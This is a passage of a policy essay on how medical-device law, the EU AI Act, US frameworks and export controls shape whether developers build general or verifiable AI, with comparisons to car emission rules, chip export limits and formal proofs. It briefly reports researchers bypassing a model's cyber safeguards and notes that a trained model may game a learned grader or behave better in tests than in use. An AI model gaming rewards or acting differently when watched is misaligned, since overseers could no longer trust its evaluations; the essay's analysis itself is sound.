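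For chatbots, a test of the model alone can be badly misleading. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they liked, such as a search engine. Newer models are much more capable, and may be better at drawing out what a worried user has failed to mention. The gap still shows why a high benchmark score can't replace a study of real users, which no regulator requires for a chatbot marketed without a medical claim.

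Under the current boundary, the public therefore has the most evidence about narrow functions and the least about broad ones. This is partly reasonable, since a badly worded note is usually less dangerous than a missed bowel obstruction. It is harder to defend when a general chatbot advises a patient whose abdominal pain could come from such an obstruction. Keith Dreyer, the radiologist who has criticised the FDA's approach to imaging AI, suggested to the advisers that regulators consider products outside the current definition of a device. Others at the meeting proposed that the FDA collect reports on how generative tools perform in real use, much as it does for the side effects of drugs.

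Collecting error reports would probably distort development less than requiring clearance. Developers would not have to list and validate every function before sale, so offering more functions would add little regulatory burden, and regulators would still learn about common failures. However, reports would miss errors that nobody recognised and would arrive only after patients had encountered the problem. Full device review would produce better evidence for the functions it covered, but makers of general chatbots might respond by blocking all medical questions, including those their models answer well.

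## How developers of general-purpose AI respond to rules

Medical device law applies to uses, so the developer of a general model can leave medical review to the firms that build products on it. Newer rules apply to the model itself, so a developer can't avoid them by rewording a label. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have mostly kept building general models, but have changed when and in which countries they release them and which functions they block. This suggests that expected rules don't make AI narrower, because if they did, these developers should by now be building less general systems.

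### Rules in force and expected by December 2026

| Rule | What it covers | Duty before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models offered in the EU | Documentation, plus safety evaluations for the largest models | Yes, though no approval is needed in advance |
| California's frontier AI law | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A published safety framework and report | No |
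| US federal testing agreements | Companies that sign one | Testing by consent | No |
| White House framework | Models above a secret threshold for cyber capability | Up to 30 days' government access, by consent | Not formally |
| US export controls | Models the government names | None until then | Yes, for foreign nationals |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office can also require a provider to take a model off the market, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

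The Commission has few people to use these powers. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent these formal requests on August 24. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A developer planning a model today would probably expect questions about its documentation long before a ban.

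Since January 2026, California's law has required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model. New York has also passed legislation on frontier AI. It is uncertain how long such laws will last, because the Trump administration wants to override some of them. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes a plan for the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have temporarily suspended certain state AI laws.

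At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models when their developers agree. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by about May 2026 and had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Around then, the White House was considering mandatory vetting of models, which its economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared to the FDA's drug approval process.

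The order that followed on June 2 was much weaker on paper. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities exceed a classified threshold. A developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, and can then give the government up to 30 days' access before trusted partners receive the model. The order explicitly does not create a power to require a licence.

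Ten days later, on June 12, the government interrupted a release by other means. It applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls of this kind, and a developer would not have predicted it from a close reading of the order.

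This explains why people disagree about whether the framework is voluntary. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that courts would quickly block any compulsory permit without a basis in statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. Both can be right, because a government that can't require a licence may still have other powers that developers don't want it to use against them.

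The administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unreleased in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read it and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Developers need some idea of a rule to anticipate it, and OpenAI can ask where this one's threshold lies while a start-up has to guess.

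Keeping a threshold secret prevents developers from tuning a model to land just below it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

### What the texts reward

The AI Act explicitly exempts some narrow uses from its high-risk rules. In sensitive fields such as hiring, credit and education, AI systems normally count as high-risk, and their providers must manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight. A system is exempt if it poses no significant risk and only performs "a narrow procedural task", such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates. Similar exemptions cover tools that improve finished human work or prepare material for a human assessment.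 None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people.

Suppose a firm sells software to recruiters. A version that sorts applications by vacancy could qualify for the exemption, but one that scores each candidate's character and ability could not. The firm therefore has a reason to leave out the scoring, even though the same language model could do both. As with medical devices, the rule mainly affects the product and its stated purpose, and the underlying model stays as general as before.

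These high-risk duties have not started. Amendments to the Act postponed them to December 2027 for standalone systems and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as 高 reports. Firms have plenty of time to prepare but less reason to do so, because a product designed in 2026 may be obsolete before the duties start.

Until the high-risk duties apply, Europe has specific safety duties for the makers of the largest models and few for firms that build on them. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East by one of the researchers behind the earlier model of general-purpose developers and specialists, warns about the opposite arrangement, in which only the specialist must meet a minimum safety standard. It argues that such a standard can make the final product less safe if it is no stricter than what the firms would have done anyway.

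The rules for models are also lighter for narrow ones. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, training compute above 10²³ operations and the ability to generate language, images or video together indicate that a model is general-purpose. A model trained only to transcribe speech would fall outside the category even if it used ten times that compute. The cost of the paperwork this avoids is trivial compared with what a general model can earn, so it seems very unlikely that a chatbot developer would switch to transcription because of it.

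Heavier duties apply above 10²⁵ operations, where the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would use 1.2 × 10²⁵. A developer who wanted to avoid the extra duties could stop early, and would get a slightly weaker model that was just as general.

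DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese company in December 2024, shows that a model can have broad capabilities even when its training computation is well below the European threshold. It rivalled the best American chatbots of its day on many tests. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the threshold.

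If the threshold affected developers' plans, training runs should cluster just below it, much as reported incomes can cluster below a tax threshold. Researchers could compare how many runs fall just under 10²⁵ with how many fall slightly further away, before and after the EU agreed the Act. But the data are poor because many developers no longer disclose training compute. If an outside estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ could be wrong by a factor of two, the true figure might be well above the threshold. A cluster could also have other causes. DeepSeek, for example, had a strong reason to save compute because export controls limited its supply of chips.

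The largest developers have not kept their models below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. Any clustering just below the threshold is more likely among smaller firms, for which a safety team is a large expense.

The White House framework applies to models based on their cyber capability instead of their compute. A developer could in principle avoid it by making a model worse only at hacking. That would risk weakening a product that programmers pay for, because finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The framework would also exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption could encourage some developers to publish cheap models openly, but these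 models can be as general as any other.

### Less testing for models that resemble earlier ones

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties. Most leading US developers signed it, though Meta refused. Its safety chapter requires less testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must normally have already gone through a full risk assessment.

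To qualify for a given risk, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would increase the risk. The developer can then skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise requires for that risk.

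As with a 510(k) predicate, an earlier review saves work on a later product. But a device firm can cite a competitor's product, while an AI developer can usually cite only its own models, because it has to know the reference model in detail. The Code also compares models by how dangerous they are, regardless of their intended use. It therefore favours smaller and cheaper members of a model family over new narrow models, and saves little work on a frontier model that outperforms everything before it.

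### Products that reached Europe late

Developers have repeatedly released general AI products in Europe after the United States:

- Google's Bard chatbot opened to US users in March 2023 and to EU users in July, after the Irish data protection authority had raised questions.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features from the EU because of competition rules, and released most of them there the following spring.
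- OpenAI's video generator Sora reached US subscribers in December 2024 and the EU in late February 2025.
- Meta's assistant arrived in the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its US launch, and at first offered only text chat.

Meta's Llama models are a close parallel to the two versions of Annalise's chest X-ray software. In September 2024 Meta released some Llama models that handled only text and others that could also interpret images. The licence let developers in the EU use the text models but not the image models. Two months earlier, Meta had said that European regulation was too unpredictable. A developer in London could still download the image models, so the effect was on where Meta offered them rather than on what it built.

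Most of these delays had little to do with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. Meta's dispute was mainly about using Europeans' posts as training data, and Apple blamed a law that requires large platforms to open up to competitors. Firms also stagger launches for ordinary reasons, such as translation and server capacity, and a company in a dispute with a regulator benefits from telling the public that the regulator is keeping a product from them. Even so, the firms responded to legal uncertainty in a consistent way, by finishing the general product, selling it elsewhere and bringing it to Europe once the risk seemed acceptable, sometimes with fewer functions.

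### Models released with functions blocked

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable for general sale with strong safeguards, and released Mythos, which has fewer, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous cyber requests and block them. Before the launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on this problem and set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

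The export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed these safeguards and got Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic says much weaker models could produce the same demonstration, but it still worked with the government to train a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. An older model answers blocked requests.

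Government pressure therefore made the product less useful for one kind of work without changing the model's abilities. The restriction mainly affects ordinary users because harmful requests are rare. If one coding request in a thousand were malicious and the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of the others, it would block about 20 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

OpenAI went through a similar process later that month. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the company limited its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The restriction covered all three model sizes, including the cheapest. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners.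 OpenAI's own post says only that the company shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that, after the wider release, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved that release.

OpenAI had known for weeks that officials were worried about cyber capability, yet presented GPT-5.6 Sol as its most capable model for cybersecurity. It put its effort into safeguards, including more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated attacks on its own defences. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, those hours would cost about $1.4 million, which is very little for a leading AI company. In terms of the earlier decision rule, validation is cheap relative to the revenue from a general model. Delay costs more, which pushes the developer to satisfy the government quickly more than to build something narrower.

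Both companies have also tried to make the next review more predictable. Anthropic is drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks (ways to get around a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to use and to find. A source told Axios that the export controls might not have happened if such a scale had existed. If governments adopted the scale, it could work a little like the FDA's special controls, where the first firms through the process help write the requirements for later ones.

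Anthropic has since changed its development schedule as well. In November its chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps the company was already taking towards them. One was to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

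The delay affects development, but regulation may not have caused it. A company might act early on rules it expects, or ask for rules that match what it already wants to do. In either case, it releases the model later, but there is no sign that the model will be less general.

### Chips designed to fit export limits

The best-documented case of designing a product to a regulatory threshold comes from AI hardware. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second, the speed of Nvidia's A100. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of its newer H100, the H800.

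A year later the government dropped the limit on data exchange and tightened the limits on computing. The new score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and so scores

148 × 16 = 2,368

Controls applied to chips with the H20's ratio of performance to area if their performance score was 2,400 or higher. The H100 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. But the rule did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the standard H100's, which made the H20 good at running trained models.

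The H20's score, 1.3% below the limit, is hard to explain by chance. Designing a chip so closely around an expected rule is also risky. In April 2025 the government decided that the H20 needed a licence too, and Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Officials changed their policy again that summer.

The episode shows that developers will build to a limit if it is public and numerical and if meeting it preserves billions in sales. It also shows that they will keep improving whatever the limit leaves out. It is weaker evidence about how limits affect what AI models can do, because Nvidia could reduce one measurable property of an existing chip design, but no comparable setting makes a language model less general. Training compute is the closest equivalent, and limiting it mostly affects how strong a model is. DeepSeek still trained V3, a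 general model, on 2,048 of the restricted H800 chips.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers have put a great deal of effort into mathematics and programming, two fields in which a computer can often check the result. They have a strong technical reason to prefer such tasks whatever regulators do, so this effort is not by itself evidence that regulation has pushed them towards verifiable AI.

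The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts the same problem many times, and a program marks each attempt, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code against a set of tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. In the version DeepSeek used for its R1 model, each attempt receives the score

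A = (r − m) ÷ s

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the average of r over all attempts at that problem, and s is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need large supplies of problems at the right difficulty.

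A program can mark millions of attempts at almost no cost. In DeepSeek's 2025 paper, an early version of R1 trained with this kind of marking improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a difficult American mathematics competition.

An open-ended radiology report provides no such signal, and paying experts to mark millions of drafts would cost too much. A second AI model could mark them cheaply, but the first model may learn to write whatever scores well, including errors the second model misses. DeepSeek avoided learned markers for its reasoning tasks partly for this reason. Progress will therefore tend to be faster where answers are easy to check, even in a country with no AI regulation.

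The timing also fits the technical explanation better. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024, and R1 followed in January 2025, the month in which the US government revoked its previous AI safety order. The EU had already adopted the AI Act, so developers could foresee duties there, but those duties are no lighter for a model that is good at mathematics. If anything, the White House framework discourages training on tasks that a program can check. A program can check whether an attack on software works, so such training can build the capability that brings a model under review.

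This training also does not necessarily produce narrow systems, because developers apply it to models that can already discuss almost anything. The result is a general model that is unusually good at mathematics and code. An answer key verifies only that an answer was right, but a regulator would also want to know whether the model will follow instructions and avoid breaking into other people's computers.

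Researchers could detect regulatory influence by looking for verifiable features that do nothing for training. One example is the machine-readable marks that the AI Act has required providers to put in AI-generated text, images, audio and video since August 2026, with a grace period until December for systems already on the market. The marks let outsiders check where a file came from, but they don't make the model better at its work or change how general it is. 高 reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a code on how to apply them. OpenAI, a signatory, combines signed records of a file's origin with an invisible watermark and has extended both to audio. It was already attaching origin records to images in 2024, before the duty applied, so the law may have spread the practice more than it started it.

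## Could regulation steer frontier AI toward verifiable systems?

Most of the rules covered so far shape AI products as a side effect. A government could also write rules to make developers build a particular kind of technology. Such a rule is technology-forcing if firms can't meet it with equipment already in wide commercial use. US limits on car exhaust are the best-documented example. Carmakers eventually met them, though some took effect many years late.

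### How the US made carmakers cut pollution

*Milestones*, a timeline from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports that the Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less pollution by 1975. That meant at most 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. Nitrogen oxides had to fall to 0.4 grams per mile a year later. In 1970, it wasn't clear how anyone would meet these limits. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), the bill's chief Senate sponsor, Edmund Muskie, accepted that industries might have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

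Carmakers made much the same point, but as an objection. Lee Iacocca and other executives warned that the cuts "could prevent continued production of automobiles", according to *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007).

By 1973 the most promising device was the catalytic converter, which makes exhaust pollutants less harmful by passing them over metals such as platinum. The US Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) records every carmaker telling the EPA that converters were not yet available and effective. The firms also predicted repeated production stoppages, and Chrysler expected many converters to fail on the road.

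The law let the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, postpone the 1975 limits for one year if the technology wasn't available and the firms had tried in good faith. He refused in 1972, but a court sent the case back, reasoning that a mistaken refusal would do more harm than a mistaken delay. In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the extra year and set interim limits. California's limits were strict enough to require catalysts, and the state bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so carmakers could learn to mass-produce the devices without risking their whole output. Ruckelshaus thought most models sold elsewhere could meet the looser national limits without catalysts.

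Yet about 81% of new cars sold in the US for the 1975 model year had an oxidising catalyst, the first type of catalytic converter. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) attributes this partly to the oil embargo, after which buyers wanted cars that used less fuel, while the other ways of meeting the emissions limits used more. Regulation alone therefore doesn't explain why carmakers adopted the catalyst so widely.

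The original limits took much longer.

| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original date | National limit reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for about a third of cars that year and the next |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

The chance of a postponement may have weakened the incentive to comply. Chen and colleagues report that Chrysler spent only 10 to 16% as much as General Motors and Ford on emissions research, and that some people suspected it of stalling. The penalty was also hard to take seriously, because a fine of up to $10,000 for each non-compliant car, more than most cars cost at the time, could have shut down a major employer.

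Patents followed regulatory pressure fairly closely. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell found 2,098 emission-control patents that firms applied for between 1970 and 1998. Applications rose in the early 1970s, declined from the middle of the decade and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s, shortly before Congress tightened the limits again. Both carmakers and parts suppliers responded. Patent counts are a poor measure of how useful the inventions were, but the timing is good evidence that the rules affected development and not just which finished products firms sold.

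The industry's cost forecasts were less reliable than the government's. The EPA later found that its own estimates had been within 20% of the actual costs, while manufacturers' had ranged from 50% too low to 140% too high. The EPA was evaluating its own forecasts, but the episode is a reason to treat AI developers' warnings about compliance costs with some caution.

### Conditions that helped

The car rules had a measurable target. A laboratory could run a car through a standard driving test and compare its exhaust with the limit. The law also left the method open, so Honda could meet the early limits with an unusual engine instead of a catalyst. No carmaker was selling catalyst-equipped cars in 1970, but the technology was within reach. The National Research Council defines a standard as technology-forcing only if someone has already shown the technology to be feasible in an experiment or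 pilot.

Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, reviews the wider literature and lists twelve conditions that make innovation more likely, including performance standards, credible enforcement, limited options for moving production abroad and an expectation that the rules will get stricter. None of these conditions guarantees innovation. California's 1990 requirement for zero-emission cars met several of them, but the state had to scale it back because carmakers couldn't produce suitable cars at a reasonable price.

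In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) compare the Clean Air Act with a 1969 US airbag mandate and argue that how a government implements a technology-forcing policy strongly affects which technologies firms develop and adopt. For catalytic converters, the government also had to bring in unleaded petrol, because lead damages them.

Verifiability in AI has no standard unit like the grams per mile used for car emissions. A regulator could measure parts of it, such as the share of an AI agent's actions that an independent program checks before they take effect, or the share of its factual statements that a cited source supports. But a system can cite every source accurately and still give dangerous advice.

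### Approval before release

A licence is the most direct instrument. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Firms then test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually sets a higher standard than they would set themselves. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well, because much of their profit comes from new products that will need approval later. That incentive could be strong in AI, where companies replace their best models within months.

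Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that support this system for drugs, and they doubt that frontier AI meets them yet.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to approve | A specific molecule | Later training or added software can change the model's risks |
| Known developers | Companies register drugs before studying them in people | The leading developers are known, but many others can modify models |
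| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, with statistics for each | Few established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Hospitals and outside scientists take part | Much of the testing happens inside the company |
| Visible development | Insurers and doctors help keep unapproved drugs out of use | Large training runs need data centres, but smaller projects are easier to hide |
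| Supporting industry and institutions | A manageable number of firms, and an established medical profession | Still taking shape |

The gap in testing has narrowed since 2024, because government evaluators now examine some frontier models by agreement with their developers. Risk is still harder to measure in AI than in drugs, because a drug trial can count cases of liver damage, while an AI evaluator may not know which disaster to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when US regulators' stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models may also learn to behave better in tests than in use.

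Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation for AI. The US government began in 1906 with the power to remove bad drugs from sale, added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962. Regulators could similarly learn what to measure in AI by starting with lighter rules. The comparison is reassuring only if they have time to learn, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that it might be hard to recover from a severe accident during that period.

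Requiring approval wouldn't necessarily favour narrow or verifiable systems. The FDA's approach discourages breadth because each use needs its own evidence. But a single review of a model's most dangerous abilities would cost about the same no matter how many harmless things the model could do. To favour verifiable systems, the regulator would have to give a faster or cheaper review to developers whose safety claims outsiders can check.

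### Liability, tax credits and government contracts

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, proposes that governments also attach lighter duties to certain kinds of AI. He is most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. Systems that are weak in at least one of the three properties could qualify for a safe harbour, which spares developers the heavier liability if they meet certain conditions.

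Suppose an autonomous general agent would earn a company $500 million a year more than a restricted version, but would have a 3% annual chance of causing $20 billion in damage. The expected damages are $600 million a year, so a company that had to pay them would sell the restricted version. If the company has only $10 billion to lose before it goes bankrupt, its expected payment falls to $300 million and it sells the autonomous agent. Compulsory insurance could make the company cover the full $600 million through its premiums, but an insurer would need some way to estimate the 3% chance.

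Developers would probably give up whichever of the three properties was easiest to give up. For many that would be autonomy, because a company can make an agent ask permission before it acts without retraining the underlying model. The result could be a very general assistant under closer human control. This might well be safer, but it would be verifiable only if the people giving permission could tell good actions from bad ones.

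In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) prefers rewards to penalties, partly because rewards are more likely to pass in the United States. One proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the credit for rare-disease research in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Hundreds of new drugs followed that law, but it also gave their makers temporary exclusive rights to sell them, so the tax credit wasn't the only incentive.

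A company could relabel ordinary research as safety research to get a subsidy. Arbel replies that elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies would make little economic sense and could damage a company's reputation, and also proposes audits. But relabelling needn't be elaborate. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and sales, and an auditor would struggle to tell how much of it the company would have done anyway.

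Another of Arbel's proposals would pay for results instead of effort by giving customers a tax credit of perhaps 10% when they buy from a certified AI provider. This resembles US tax credits for energy-efficient appliances, which also led foreign manufacturers to redesign products for American buyers. But some of the properties Arbel wants to certify, such as resistance to deceptive behaviour, have no agreed test, unlike a refrigerator's electricity use. A credit for verifiable systems would be easier to administer if it started with properties that already have an agreed test.

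Government contracts could be an even smaller first step. Arbel suggests giving safety leaders priority in federal procurement. Without a new law on AI, an agency buying software for a power grid could ask for a proof that the program can't corrupt its own memory. Such a contract would reward a developer for making that product verifiable, whatever else the developer's models can do.

### Regulating companies instead of models

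All of these instruments need a rule about whom they cover. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests basing coverage on a property of the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The regulator could then look at a covered company's security, testing and internal use of AI as well as the models it releases.

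Their main complaint about thresholds based on training compute is that compute has become a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill from that year. It was a new type of model that gives better answers when it has more computing time per question, and none of that time counts toward training compute.

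Compute is also hard to define. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data for it. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover the model only if the operations used to generate the data count toward the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs and about models that keep learning after release. They warn that developers may exploit whichever definition is chosen to stay just below the threshold, and that regulators would then have to spend their time auditing training runs.

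Regulation triggered by dangerous behaviour would avoid these problems but create a worse one, because a developer could escape regulation by not looking for the behaviour. This may be the most important point for anyone who wants verifiable AI, since a company should never be better off because nobody can check its systems.

Companies might split themselves up to stay below a spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that such splits would be easy to notice. They acknowledge that they have no comparable answer for dangerous models that spread to many small developers.

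A company-based trigger removes the incentive to make a model slightly smaller, but it treats narrow and general systems the same. A developer spending $2 billion a year would be covered whichever it built, so any push toward verifiable systems would have to come from the duties the regulation imposes.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Technology-forcing works best when the technology is nearly ready, so a lot depends on how far engineers can verify advanced AI. The most ambitious proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It has three parts:

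- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings
- a specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right

Imagine an AI that controls the chlorine in a town's water supply. The world model consists of equations for how chlorine spreads and breaks down at different rates of flow. The specification requires the concentration to stay between a minimum that kills germs and a maximum that is safe to drink. Before each change of dose, the verifier tries to prove that the water will stay within those limits at every rate of flow the model allows. The change goes ahead if the proof succeeds; otherwise, a simpler, more cautious controller takes over.

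A small, separate program can check the proof, so engineers could use a very complicated AI without trusting it or understanding how it chose the dose. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

It is hard to show through testing alone that failures are very rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, an examiner needs about three million tests without a single failure, and the tests have to resemble real use. Random tests also don't represent an attacker who searches for the one input that makes the system fail. A proof can cover every input included in the mathematical model it uses.

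But the guarantee is only as good as the world model. If ε is the proven limit on the probability of harm when the world model is right, and δ is the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters, then

probability of harm ≤ ε + δ

Suppose the proof gives an ε of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance (δ) that the engineers forgot about an old pipe that reacts with chlorine. The overall limit is then about 1%, and a stronger proof would hardly change it. Engineers can reduce δ by measuring pipes and running experiments. But for an AI that negotiates contracts or gives medical advice, the world model would have to describe how people react, and nobody has reliable equations for that.

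### What machine-checked proofs can now cover

The outlook for formally verifying ordinary software has improved quickly. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. In a famous example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years even though it has only about 8,700 lines of C code. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that its Claude models had written machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in a library first.

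The seL4 proof covers everything the program is supposed to do, while the new proofs cover particular security properties, so the two achievements aren't directly comparable. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash because of a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. Even so, a company can now give an AI model much of the work that used to require scarce experts.

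This changes what a regulator could reasonably demand. A few years ago, requiring proofs of basic security for software in hospitals or power stations would have been far too expensive. Such a rule now looks more like the catalyst requirement of 1973, in that the technology has been shown to work but there is little experience of mass production. The rule would also have a clear pass mark, because a proof checker either accepts or rejects a proof.

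The same method can't be applied directly to a general model. "Never read outside the assigned memory" is a rule about a program's instructions, and the programming language gives each instruction an exact meaning. "Never help anyone build a weapon" can't be stated in those terms, because whether an answer about chemistry helps a weapon-maker depends on what the person already knows and what equipment they have, and none of that is in the model's code.

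The model's own calculations are well defined, so researchers can prove some things about them. For small image classifiers, they have proved that tiny changes to a particular picture can't change the answer. But a frontier model has vastly more parameters, and its behaviour comes from training, not from a design in which each part has a known purpose. To prove such a model safe, researchers would also have to translate "safe" into a statement about numbers, which is the hardest step.

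The Anthropic project avoids this problem by proving properties of the model's output. Claude is a general model, but nobody had to prove anything about Claude itself because a separate program checks the proofs. A regulator who wants verifiable results may therefore not need narrow AI in fields where outsiders can easily check the output.

Like the proof of an insulin pump's maximum dose, these proofs cover only the stated property. For example, a program can be proved never to corrupt its memory even if it does nothing at all. Proofs also depend on assumptions about the rest of the machine. The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor and the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, both worked correctly.

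### Gaming, recombination and relocation

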